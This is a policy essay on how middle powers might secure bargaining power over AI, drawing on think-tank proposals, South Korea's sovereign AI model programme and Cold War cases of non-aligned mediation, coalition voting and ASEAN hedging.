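Winter-Levy's paper for Carnegie defines four scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the size of the frontier premium: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. If the premium is small, countries that use AI well gain the advantage, and fast progress leaves slow adopters further behind. If it is large, the main problem is access, and slow progress at least gives governments time to negotiate. The paper finds that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

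This is good advice for countries that already have a chokepoint. For others it is slow and uncertain. Taiwan's investments in the early 1980s took decades to pay off, and if AI progresses quickly, a country that starts now would probably be too late.

A Chatham House paper sets out four options for middle states: specialise, align, share or hedge. Specialising means becoming indispensable in one segment of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, and trading that position for guaranteed access to models or compute. The paper warns governments not to sell such assets, citing Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Aligning means accepting one superpower's technology in return for better terms, as the United Arab Emirates has done. The paper calls this a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to supply. Sharing means pooling money and rules with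 other states, with the EU as the main example. Hedging means mixing systems from several countries.

Japan, cited as an example of hedging, uses Nvidia chips, American cloud services and its own language models. This mix protects Japan if one company fails, but it is hardly hedging between rival powers, because Washington could disrupt most of it at once.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Japan, South Korea and Europe would share large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each controlled its own applications and data. They would concentrate on robots and software for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars and admits existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It wants public buyers to close part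 of the gap by promising orders in advance.

Unlike the other two, Brookings says middle powers should not use chokepoints to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The record supports that warning as it applies to open threats. But a state gains from being hard to replace even if it never makes a threat, so Carnegie's advice to acquire such positions still holds.

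In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers not to join the race to build frontier models. They argue that middle powers were never going to win it but can lead in using AI to transform their working economies and bureaucracies. Ball has advised the White House on AI, and American companies would profit if other countries took this advice, but that does not make it wrong. Money spent copying a frontier model may soon be wasted because the models improve every few months, while a reformed tax office or hospital can use whichever model is best.

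The plan depends on continued access, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee it. Forethought, a research group, suggests hosting frontier companies' data centres, buying shares in the companies, and using so much AI that cutting a country off would be expensive. Heavy use gives a company more to lose, but it also makes an interruption worse for the country. The order of June 2026 showed that Washington could impose an interruption regardless of what the company wanted.

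In a June 2026 interview described by Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could still develop frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, though he thinks they are unlikely to try. A single middle state would do better to spend most of the money on adoption unless it expects a long cut-off.

### What South Korea's models have achieved

Several middle states have funded their own models. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. South Korea has come closest to the leaders. In 2025 its government launched a competition among domestic teams, aiming for about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models.

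South Korea ranked a distant third in 2025, behind the United States and China, with eight notable models. Stanford University's AI Index first counted five, then raised the number after the country's science ministry asked it to check more models (The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*). Such counts are a poor measure of quality, because a model can be notable and still be far behind the leaders.

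Scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, are more informative. In August 2026 Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47, the best result from any country except the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The other three teams' models scored between 31 and 37 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). In November the best American model had 63 and the best Chinese model 60 (iNews24, 2026). China's best model therefore met South Korea's target of 95 per cent of the top score, while Motif 3 reached about 75 per cent. The index is not an exact scale, but the gap is large.

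The ministry eliminated Motif anyway, because expert and user assessments made up 60 of the 100 points and the start-up did less well on usability. That choice makes sense if the aim is a model that Korean offices will use. But in October about 91 per cent of Korean AI-app users used ChatGPT, according to iNews24.

Officials have since acknowledged that models such as Mythos changed the competition. The government plans to start a second project in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment that companies must match. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. About 3.9 trillion won, or 83 per cent of the public money, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. The public investment is about half a per cent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026.

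South Korea can buy these chips without an American licence today, but a change of policy in Washington could hold up four-fifths of the budget. One of the remaining teams, Upstage, is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Using its chips would reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia but not on Taiwan, because TSMC makes them.

Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says that companies and public institutions would probably choose a frontier model over the national one once they had access to one. A domestic model would still give a ministry a fallback if it lost access to American systems and could not trust Chinese ones with its data. Building one also trains engineers who could adapt foreign models. But a domestic model gives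 South Korea less bargaining power than its memory chips do, because Nvidia could not ship most of its AI processors without those chips, while no American company depends on a South Korean model.

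## Non-aligned and neutral states as go-betweens in the Cold War

A middle state without a chokepoint can still be useful to both rivals as a broker, carrying proposals, information or assurances between them and helping shape what they agree. Non-aligned and neutral governments often did this during the Cold War. Declassified records give an unusually full picture of one case, the attempt by eight governments in 1962 to rescue the nuclear test ban talks.

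### Earthquakes and inspectors

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. As public alarm grew, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three governments stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

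Underground tests were the main difficulty, because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. An explosion should first push the ground toward every instrument, whereas an earthquake pushes toward some and pulls away from others. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966) describes how American tests in late 1958 weakened the Geneva estimate. Background noise hid the first motion of faint signals more often than the experts had assumed. American physicists also calculated that a country could muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had proved it would work in practice.

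Washington therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. In 1960, according to TIME's chronology, it suggested 20 inspections and Moscow offered three. Seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand, so nobody knew how many Soviet tremors would look suspicious. Many of the American scientists at the 1959 talks concluded, as Moscow did, that the number of inspections was a political question.

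The Soviet government called inspection a cover for spying. Khrushchev gave another reason for opposing it in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In November Moscow withdrew its earlier offers on inspection. It proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, monitored by each side's own instruments, and a suspension of underground tests until the powers agreed on general disarmament. The three-power talks broke down in January 1962.

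### Eight newcomers in Geneva

By then Washington and Moscow had agreed to try a larger forum. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962. It had five members from NATO (though France never took its seat), five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

The eight were a mixed group. Only Burma, Ethiopia, India and Egypt had been full participants in the Belgrade conference. Sweden was neutral, and Brazil and Mexico were parties to a defence treaty with the United States.

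The committee's procedure favoured the superpowers. An American and a Soviet delegate were its permanent co-chairmen, and a sub-committee of the three nuclear powers negotiated the test ban. According to Jain's *India and Nuclear Disarmament* (1962), a secret paper for the Indian foreign ministry, India had suggested forming the sub-committee. The eight could make proposals in the full committee but had no seat on the sub-committee.

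They also had much to learn. The American delegate Robert Martin recalls in ADST (2016), a set of interviews with American diplomats, that the newcomers seemed to expect a treaty within six to eight weeks, but that most of them soon mastered the subject and made useful contributions. India and Sweden sent strong technical teams, while the Nigerian and Ethiopian delegations had no scientists, as President Kennedy's science adviser noted in August of that year (Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*).

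### What the eight proposed

On 16 April the eight submitted a two-page joint memorandum. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) reprints it with the Soviet reply.

Under their plan, each country's existing observation posts would detect explosions, and governments could agree to add new posts. An international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and report any explosion or suspicious event. Every party would have to give the commission the facts it needed, and "could invite" it to visit the site. If the commission still could not tell what had happened, it would consult the country concerned about further steps, including on-site verification. That country would owe it "speedy and full co-operation". After the commission reported,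 each party would decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

The West would have had to give up its plan for internationally staffed posts on Soviet territory, and Moscow would have had to let an outside body assess Soviet earthquakes. Inspection was the hardest point, and the eight did not say whether a country could refuse a visit.

Moscow announced three days later that it would study the proposals as a basis for negotiation. Its motive was obvious, since the United States was about to begin a new series of atmospheric tests and a quick acceptance made Washington look like the obstacle. That month the Soviet ambassador asked the American secretary of state why Washington had not done the same (Rusk, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*). The United States and Britain then accepted the memorandum, but only as "one of the bases".

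The American acceptance was largely tactical. In a confidential State Department cable of 16 May, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the US delegates explained that they had discussed the memorandum for four weeks without giving up any part of the American position. They wanted to create the "impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". They worried that Moscow might submit a draft treaty that claimed to carry out the eight's plan, because they had no instructions for responding to one.

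### One text, two readings

The three nuclear powers argued about the memorandum throughout May. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) contains the Soviet reading in the words of the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin. Some of the Soviet views in the table come instead from the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962), in which the American delegate, Arthur Dean, summarised them with obvious hostility.

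| Point | What the eight wrote | Soviet reading | American and British reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation posts | Existing national posts, with new ones by agreement | National posts only, including any new ones | One agreed system, with common standards and perhaps some international posts |
| Commission | A few scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries | Analyses the data that governments choose to send | Includes representatives of the nuclear powers, with no single-member veto on inspections |
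| Inspection | Parties "could invite" the commission | The country concerned decides | The country must issue an invitation if the commission asks |

The British delegate, Joseph Godber, made the most careful case for compulsory inspection in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1962). Paragraph 4 of the memorandum obliged a country to supply the facts about a suspicious event, and paragraph 5 obliged it to co-operate fully. Godber argued that if the commission could not get the facts without a visit, a country that refused one would break both obligations, so there was "an obligation to invite". The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, replied that the duty in paragraph 5 referred back to paragraph 4, which mentioned visits only by invitation. He told the West to accept the memorandum as it stood.

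Tsarapkin's reading is closer to the words about visits, and Godber's is closer to the words about co-operation. The sponsors could have settled the matter, but their accounts differed. The Burmese delegate later told the United Nations that the commission "might be invited" to inspect in certain circumstances. At the same meeting, the Bulgarian delegate quoted India as saying that the commission would take all the decisions on inspection.

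The eight had probably left the point vague on purpose, since a clear answer would have led one side or the other to reject the memorandum. Ethiopia's delegate told the committee that it was an attempt to break the deadlock and "not a blueprint for a treaty". Because it was vague, both sides accepted it within days, but each could also claim the eight's support for its old position. The American cable expressed relief that the sponsors had been reluctant to enter the dispute by giving a definitive interpretation.

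### Whether the memorandum moved anyone

James Barrington of Burma, one of the memorandum's sponsors, made the strongest claim for it. On 16 October, he told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962) that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation", though the nuclear powers had not used it entirely as the sponsors intended. Moscow had gone from rejecting any international control to accepting a scientific commission that it might invite to inspect. The West had moved toward national posts and fewer inspections.

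Barrington was right about which way both sides were moving. On 29 May Dean acknowledged that national networks would have a real role and that the commission would decide when to call for an inspection. Earlier Western plans gave that right to the rival nuclear side. But new technical data explain part of the Western shift. A document published by the National Security Archive records Rusk telling the Soviet ambassador that the data allowed a cut in the number of control posts from about 180 to 80.

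The Soviet concession was smaller than it looked because, as Dean pointed out, a commission with no right to enter the Soviet Union posed no danger to Soviet secrets. In August a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told Wiesner and Dean that Moscow's objections to inspection were political, not technical. A better scientific commission could not have answered political objections.

Neither side had conceded much by 6 November, when the General Assembly voted on a resolution asking the nuclear powers to stop all tests by 1 January 1963. If they had not agreed on a full treaty by then, they were to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, and suspend underground tests, monitored by an international scientific commission. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the United States and Britain voted against the deadline, and the Soviet bloc voted against the clause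 that included the commission. The resolution as a whole passed by 75 votes to 0, with 21 abstentions.

### The treaty made in Moscow

The agreement the powers finally reached came from a different draft. In the summer of 1962 two young American officials, James Goodby and Thomas Pickering, wrote a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Britain commented on five drafts before the Pentagon saw one. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered Moscow a choice between this text and a comprehensive ban with inspections, and Moscow refused both.

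The Cuban missile crisis in October made both leaders more interested in a deal. By the end of the year Khrushchev was willing to accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans came down to seven, and Kennedy was privately ready to consider five or six. Goodby recalls in ADST that most officials doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three.

With that gap still open, Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote secretly to Khrushchev. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty was the Goodby and Pickering text with minor changes. Because it allowed underground tests, it needed no inspectors or international commission.

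None of the eight sponsors of the memorandum took part, and they mattered more as signatories than as authors. Another US State Department *Editorial Note* quotes an American report from Moscow that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join in order to isolate China, which was preparing its first nuclear test. More than 100 governments signed within months, including all eight sponsors.

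The treaty also gave the eight less than they had asked for. At the United Nations, Barrington had doubted that a ban that did not cover underground tests would last, and had warned that a failed ban could do more harm than no ban. The treaty lasted, but testing continued, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine.

The final treaty would probably have looked the same without the memorandum. Both sides had proposed a ban in the three environments before the eight joined the talks, and the treaty did not cover the memorandum's main subject, how to police underground tests. But the eight made it harder to abandon the talks in 1962. In the May cable, American officials advised Washington to relate any new proposal "at least superficially" to the eight's memorandum, a sign that the eight had some influence.

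### India and the prisoners in Korea

India had more success in Korea, although its plan also failed at first. By the spring of 1952 the two sides in the Korean War had settled most of the terms of a truce, but not the return of prisoners. The US-led UN Command held about 170,000 people and reported that only about 70,000 would go home willingly. President Truman refused to send the rest back by force. China and North Korea demanded the return of all their men, as the Geneva Convention seemed to require.

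In November 1952 India's delegate at the United Nations, V. K. Krishna Menon, proposed a compromise on the repatriation of Korean War prisoners. Nobody would use force to send prisoners home or to keep them from going. A commission of four neutral nations would take charge of them while their governments tried to persuade them to return, and a later political conference would take up the cases of those who still refused. The Americans objected that the plan could leave prisoners in custody indefinitely, and supported it only after amendments. The General Assembly adopted it on 3 December by 54 votes to 5, but Moscow and Beijing rejected it.

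Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors wanted to end the Korean War. Within weeks China offered to hand over prisoners who refused repatriation to a neutral state. The prisoner agreement of 8 June followed India's plan closely and made India chair of a five-nation commission with Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice came seven weeks later.

India also supplied about 6,000 soldiers to guard about 22,600 prisoners who had been held by the UN side and about 350 held by the other. The South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, would not let the Indian troops cross his territory, so American helicopters carried them to the demilitarised zone. The commission often split, with its two Western-leaning members against its two communist ones. India sided with Sweden and Switzerland against forcing prisoners to attend interviews with officials from home. Only about 3 per cent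 of the prisoners from UN custody chose to return. In January 1954 India handed the rest back to the UN Command, which freed them over China's protests.

India's plan let each side say it had kept its principle, but only after Moscow had decided to settle. India got little thanks, and when the General Assembly discussed who should attend the political conference on Korea, the United States opposed giving India a seat.

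### Neutral drafters at Helsinki

After preparatory talks in Helsinki, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe opened there in 1973 and ended in August 1975 with a Final Act signed by 35 states. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and in return Western governments wanted easier travel, family reunification and a freer flow of information.

The neutral and non-aligned states at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe were Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta, often joined by Liechtenstein and San Marino. Every decision needed the consensus of all 35 participating states. Finland hosted, and diplomats from the neutral states ran many of the informal drafting groups.

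Their best-known compromise came in July 1974, when the talks had stalled over the section on human contacts. Moscow wanted the section to make all its promises subject to national law, and the West feared that this would cancel them. Both sides accepted the neutrals' proposal to move the point about national laws to the conference's general principles, which applied to every section, and to include only an indirect reference to it in the text on contacts.

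The group did even more at the follow-up meeting in Madrid, which opened in 1980 and nearly collapsed after Poland declared martial law. Its members submitted a complete draft in December 1981 and a revised one in March 1983, which became the basis of the document that all 35 states adopted that September. They reworked their own text as the two sides objected, which the eight had avoided doing in 1962.

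They were not always disinterested. In July 1975 Malta held up the final summit until the other governments accepted its wording on the Mediterranean.

### Sweden's seismologists

In August 1962 Wiesner told Kennedy that the Geneva talks had made the Swedes so interested in the technical problems of disarmament that they would probably set up their own research group.

Sweden already had nuclear experts because its defence research institute had been studying how to build nuclear weapons. Under Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation for most of the committee's existence, the government applied that expertise to detecting nuclear tests. In 1965 it proposed a "detection club" of countries that would exchange seismic data, and later in the decade it built a seismic station at Hagfors. Sweden also wanted the data for itself, since Soviet test sites were close by.

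In 1976 the committee's successor body accepted a Swedish proposal for a group of scientific experts. Swedish scientists chaired the group for 20 years. Its members worked out how national stations could send comparable data to a common centre and ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies on that work. It provides for 170 seismic stations, most run by national institutes, which send data to a centre in Vienna for analysis. Governments then draw their own conclusions. This is close to what the eight outlined in 1962. The treaty adopted the West's reading on inspections, because a country must admit inspectors if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council vote for a visit.

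The treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and India, among others, have not ratified it. The stations operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Sweden could not make the great powers give up testing, but it removed much of their technical excuse for refusing, and its method was ready when they decided to negotiate.

### Whether a mediator should be neutral

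In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd challenged the common assumption that a mediator should favour neither side. His argument concerns mediators who try to prevent a fight by telling one side how determined the other is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments A and B are dividing something worth 100. If A asks for 50, B accepts. If A asks for 80, a weak B accepts but a determined B fights, which leaves A with 30. A thinks both kinds of B are equally likely, so it asks for 80, which yields 55 on average instead of a certain 50.

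Now a mediator joins who can tell a weak B from a determined one nine times out of ten. A mediator that cares only about peace will always call B determined, so that A asks for 50, which never starts a fight. A knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator that wants A to do well has no reason to exaggerate B's determination. When it thinks B is weak, it advises A to ask for 80, which is worth 75 to A on average. When it thinks B is determined, asking for 80 is worth only 35 on average, so it advises A to settle for 50. A can believe this advice, and the chance of a fight falls from 50 to 5 per cent.

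In 1962 the eight non-aligned states resembled the mediator that cares only about peace. Wiesner reported that most of the neutrals, and American allies too, would accept inspection by invitation because they thought the arms race was far more dangerous than any secret testing. The neutrals would therefore have recommended almost any treaty, so Washington could learn little from their advice about whether a particular one was safe.

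Macmillan had more influence, although he too wanted a ban badly. Goodby says that when he wanted Kennedy to hear an idea, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to London, and Macmillan put it to the president. Goodby may overrate a channel he ran, and Britain was a party to the talks as well as an intermediary. Still, Kennedy could assume that Macmillan would not knowingly endanger the United States, because Britain depended on it for defence.

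Statistical studies disagree about whether bias helps mediators succeed. Burcu Savun (2008) found that biased mediators, and those with better information about the parties, were more likely to succeed. Robert Rauchhaus (2006) found that impartial mediators generally did better, though biased ones could also help. Isak Svensson (2009) found that civil war peace deals brokered by biased mediators more often included arrangements such as power-sharing.

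These studies are hard to compare because mediators do not take on conflicts at random. A biased power may step in only where it has enough influence to succeed, which would make bias look useful, or only in the worst crises, which would make it look harmful. Bernd Beber (2012) tried to correct for this selection and found that impartial mediators had an advantage.

Kydd's theory also covers only one of a go-between's tasks, which is persuading a rival to accept a risk. A go-between probably does this better if that rival already trusts it. In Korea and at Helsinki, the rivals needed guards whom both could accept, or wording that neither had to attribute to the other, and a neutral state could offer these more easily than an ally of one side could.

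### When go-betweens succeeded

- Both rivals already wanted a settlement. Moscow and Beijing rejected India's plan for the prisoners in 1952 and accepted most of it in 1953.
- The remaining dispute was about wording, procedure or saving face. The eight failed where agreement would have exposed Soviet military weakness.
- The go-between supplied something useful besides advice, such as India's guards or Sweden's seismic expertise.
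- It explained and revised its own proposal when the rivals disagreed about it, as the neutral states did in Madrid.
- The rules gave it a place in the negotiations. At Helsinki every state had to consent, while in Geneva three powers could take the test ban away and settle it in Moscow.

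## Middle states acting as a group

The eight states that tried to rescue the test ban talks had little that the nuclear powers needed, and in 1963 those powers finished the treaty without them. A group is harder to ignore if its members jointly control something the great powers need, such as a large market or the signatures a treaty depends on. The group must then stay together when a great power makes separate offers to its members.

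### Why joining helps and why groups break up

At the United Nations every state has one vote, so small states can outvote large ones. A company that would leave one small country to avoid a costly rule may obey it if ten countries adopt it. A great power can impose tariffs on one country with little harm to its own exporters, but punishing ten would hurt many more of them. The political scientist Robert Keohane wrote in 1969 that small and middle powers may achieve little together but "can do virtually nothing separately" (quoted in Kuik, *Hedging via Institutions*, 2022).

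Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company earns a profit of 10 in each of ten countries, and that all ten adopt a safety rule that would cost the company 55 to meet. Leaving those countries would cost it 100, so it complies. If only five countries keep the rule, leaving them would cost it 50, so it leaves. The rule therefore needs at least six supporters.

Suppose also that the company changes its product worldwide, so every country gains 3 from the rule whether or not it keeps the rule itself. A great power that dislikes the rule can persuade four countries to drop it for almost nothing, since the other six are enough to sustain it. The rule now needs all six, but one of them will leave for slightly more than 3. The rule then fails, and the ten countries together lose benefits worth 30.

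The group is stronger if only members receive the benefits, as with a shared supercomputer. Each country that leaves then gives up 3, so buying out five of them costs about 15. The group is stronger still if members cannot leave one at a time. For example, an EU government cannot exempt a company from an EU regulation in return for a data centre.

### The non-proliferation bargain

In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The same eight members of the Geneva disarmament committee objected to a treaty that would bind only states without nuclear weapons. In a joint memorandum that September, they asked for steps to halt the arms race and reduce existing stocks, either in the treaty or soon after it. In November the General Assembly voted 93 to 0 to adopt principles they had drafted, including an acceptable balance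 of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

By early 1967 the superpowers were close to a joint text. According to an Indian record, *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967), the deputies of the eight delegations met on 10 March to discuss a response. Tello of Mexico wanted a minimum common stand immediately, because nobody would be able to change the text once Washington and Moscow had agreed on it. Osman of Egypt refused, saying that the group was neither a bloc nor a sub-committee and that Egypt wanted to remain free to state its position in the full committee. At most he would consider a joint paper near the end of the year. Tello pointed out that the eight had written joint memoranda before, but Osman did not change his position.

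The eight wanted different things. Mexico had just signed a treaty making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone and wanted to protect such zones. Brazil wanted the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering work. India wanted protection and limits on existing arsenals, because China had tested a bomb in 1964. Egypt worried mostly about Israel.

Tello was right about the timetable. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. But Mexico went ahead alone and proposed amendments in September, and in January 1968 the superpowers accepted weaker versions of most of them. Sweden then persuaded them to strengthen the disarmament clause by adding "at an early date" and the word "nuclear".

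| Demand | What entered the treaty | What the treaty left out |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Article VI: all parties will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and disarm | Deadlines and specific measures, such as a full test ban |
| Peaceful use | Article IV: a right to nuclear energy, and cooperation that considers the needs of developing areas | Any fixed amount of help |
| Nuclear explosions for engineering | Article V: nuclear powers will share the benefits cheaply | A right for other states to carry out their own |
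| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Article VII: states may still create them | A duty on nuclear powers to respect them |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Nothing; a separate Security Council resolution offered help | A binding guarantee |

The superpowers made these concessions because the treaty would achieve little unless countries able to build weapons signed it. Those countries included West Germany, Japan and Italy, which also pressed for peaceful use, so the non-aligned states were not solely responsible for Article IV. The superpowers gave up little by promising future talks, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

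The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Five of the eight voted in favour. Brazil, Burma and India abstained, and India never joined the treaty.

The non-aligned states had a second chance to bargain as a group in 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it beyond its first 25 years. Many wanted short extensions, which would have let them keep pressing for disarmament. Their ministers met in Bandung that April but could not agree on a position, and South Africa supported a permanent extension. The conference adopted it in May along with a set of non-binding disarmament principles. After that, the non-aligned states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

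### The New International Economic Order

Developing countries were far more united in 1974, when they tried to change the rules of world trade. President Houari Boumédiène of Algeria, who chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for a special session of the General Assembly soon after the Arab oil embargo began. On 1 May the Assembly adopted without a vote a declaration and programme for a New International Economic Order. Its supporters wanted higher and steadier prices for raw materials, easier access to rich countries' markets, cheaper technology, debt relief and more control over foreign companies.

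That December the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six opponents, and Japan, France and Canada abstained. The 16 governments that voted against or abstained accounted for more than half of the world's trade.

The General Assembly can recommend trade rules but cannot impose them. Governments negotiated tariffs in a separate body, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), where no country had to make a concession it disliked. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's voting power depended on its financial contribution, and the United States alone could block major changes.

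The practical results were small. Developing countries asked for a $6 billion fund to steady commodity prices by buying and selling stockpiles. In 1980 governments agreed on $750 million, and the fund did not begin work until 1989. In 1979 GATT's members permanently allowed rich countries to offer lower tariffs to poorer ones, but each rich country still chooses what to offer.

Rich countries also made separate offers. In February 1975, two months after the vote on the Charter, the European Community signed the Lomé Convention with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, most of them former colonies of its members. The convention gave them easier access to the European market and money to compensate for falling export earnings. The 46 states then had less reason to keep fighting for worldwide rules that would have shared those advantages with Asia and Latin America.

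Only the oil-exporting members had a real means of pressure, and they never withheld oil to win better prices for other countries' copper or tea. Their price rises also hurt poor countries that imported oil.

Latin American debtors showed the same weakness in 1984. Eleven governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, and could have ruined several large American banks if they had all refused to pay. That September, creditors offered Mexico, one of the largest debtors, more time to repay and lower interest, and the debtors never jointly refused to pay.

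### How united the non-aligned were in UN votes

The Rice index measures a group's unity by dividing the difference between its yes and no votes by their sum, so 1 means complete unity and 0 an even split. It ignores abstentions. Arend Lijphart's 1963 measure counts two states as agreeing fully if they vote the same way and half agreeing if only one abstains, then averages the result over every pair in the group. The table applies both measures to three votes.

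| Vote | Group | For, against, abstaining | Rice index | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation treaty, June 1968 | The eight in Geneva | 5, 0, 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Charter of Economic Rights, December 1974 | Non-Aligned Movement members voting | All in favour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, January 1980 | Non-Aligned Movement members voting | About 57, 9, 17 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

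The Rice index ignores abstentions, so it treats the eight as fully united in 1968, although three of them had abstained on the non-proliferation treaty. Non-aligned states often abstained to disagree without offending a superpower, so Lijphart's measure, which counts abstentions, suits them better. Their unity also had little to do with what they achieved. They got little on the Charter despite being completely united, but several of their demands entered the treaty even though they were divided over it.

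Voting studies cover far more cases. Soo Yeon Kim and Bruce Russett (1996) analysed General Assembly votes from 1991 to 1993 and found that a division between rich and poor countries had replaced the one between East and West, so developing countries continued to vote together after the Cold War. But Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017) warned that scores based on how often states vote alike depend on what comes up for a vote. If the Assembly votes every year on similar resolutions about Palestine or colonialism, states that agree about those subjects look united even if they disagree about trade.

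Aid can also weaken a group's unity. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) studied 143 countries between 1973 and 2002 and found that American grants and budget support led recipients to vote with the United States more often.

### ASEAN's shared insurance

ASEAN has lasted longer than most joint efforts by middle states because it requires less of its members. Kuik calls its approach group hedging, "a converged but not necessarily coordinated act". The members use the same institutions to reduce similar risks without agreeing on a common policy toward China or the United States.

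He divides the policy into three activities. *Binding* means drawing every major power into regular talks, as ASEAN did when it founded a regional security forum in 1994. *Buffering* means keeping any one power from dominating those talks. When ASEAN set up the East Asia Summit in 2005, it invited India, Australia and New Zealand, which many observers saw as a way to dilute China's influence, and it admitted the United States and Russia in 2010. *Building* means adding practical cooperation to the talks, such as the network of currency swaps with China, Japan and South Korea that began in 2000 and became a common pool ten years later. No member is known to have drawn on the pool, so its value as insurance is hard to judge.

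ASEAN also lets its members keep separate policies. The group kept its distance from the Quad, the partnership of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, though nearly all ASEAN members worked with Quad countries individually.

The weakness of this arrangement is that one member can block a statement. In 2012, under the chairmanship of Cambodia, which relied heavily on Chinese aid, ASEAN foreign ministers failed to issue a communiqué for the first time in 45 years because of a dispute over the South China Sea. Kuik accepts that ASEAN's institutions have been ineffective on Myanmar and inadequate in the South China Sea, but he considers them indispensable because no other regional arrangement includes all the major powers.

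Most of ASEAN's members have split between WAICO and Pax Silica over AI. The region therefore has ties to both sides, but this does little for a member that loses its chip licence, because Singapore cannot pass restricted chips on to Malaysia.

### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

Middle states have enough votes at the United Nations to set up AI institutions, and they have used them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Under the resolution, the panel assesses evidence on non-military AI but does not prescribe policy.

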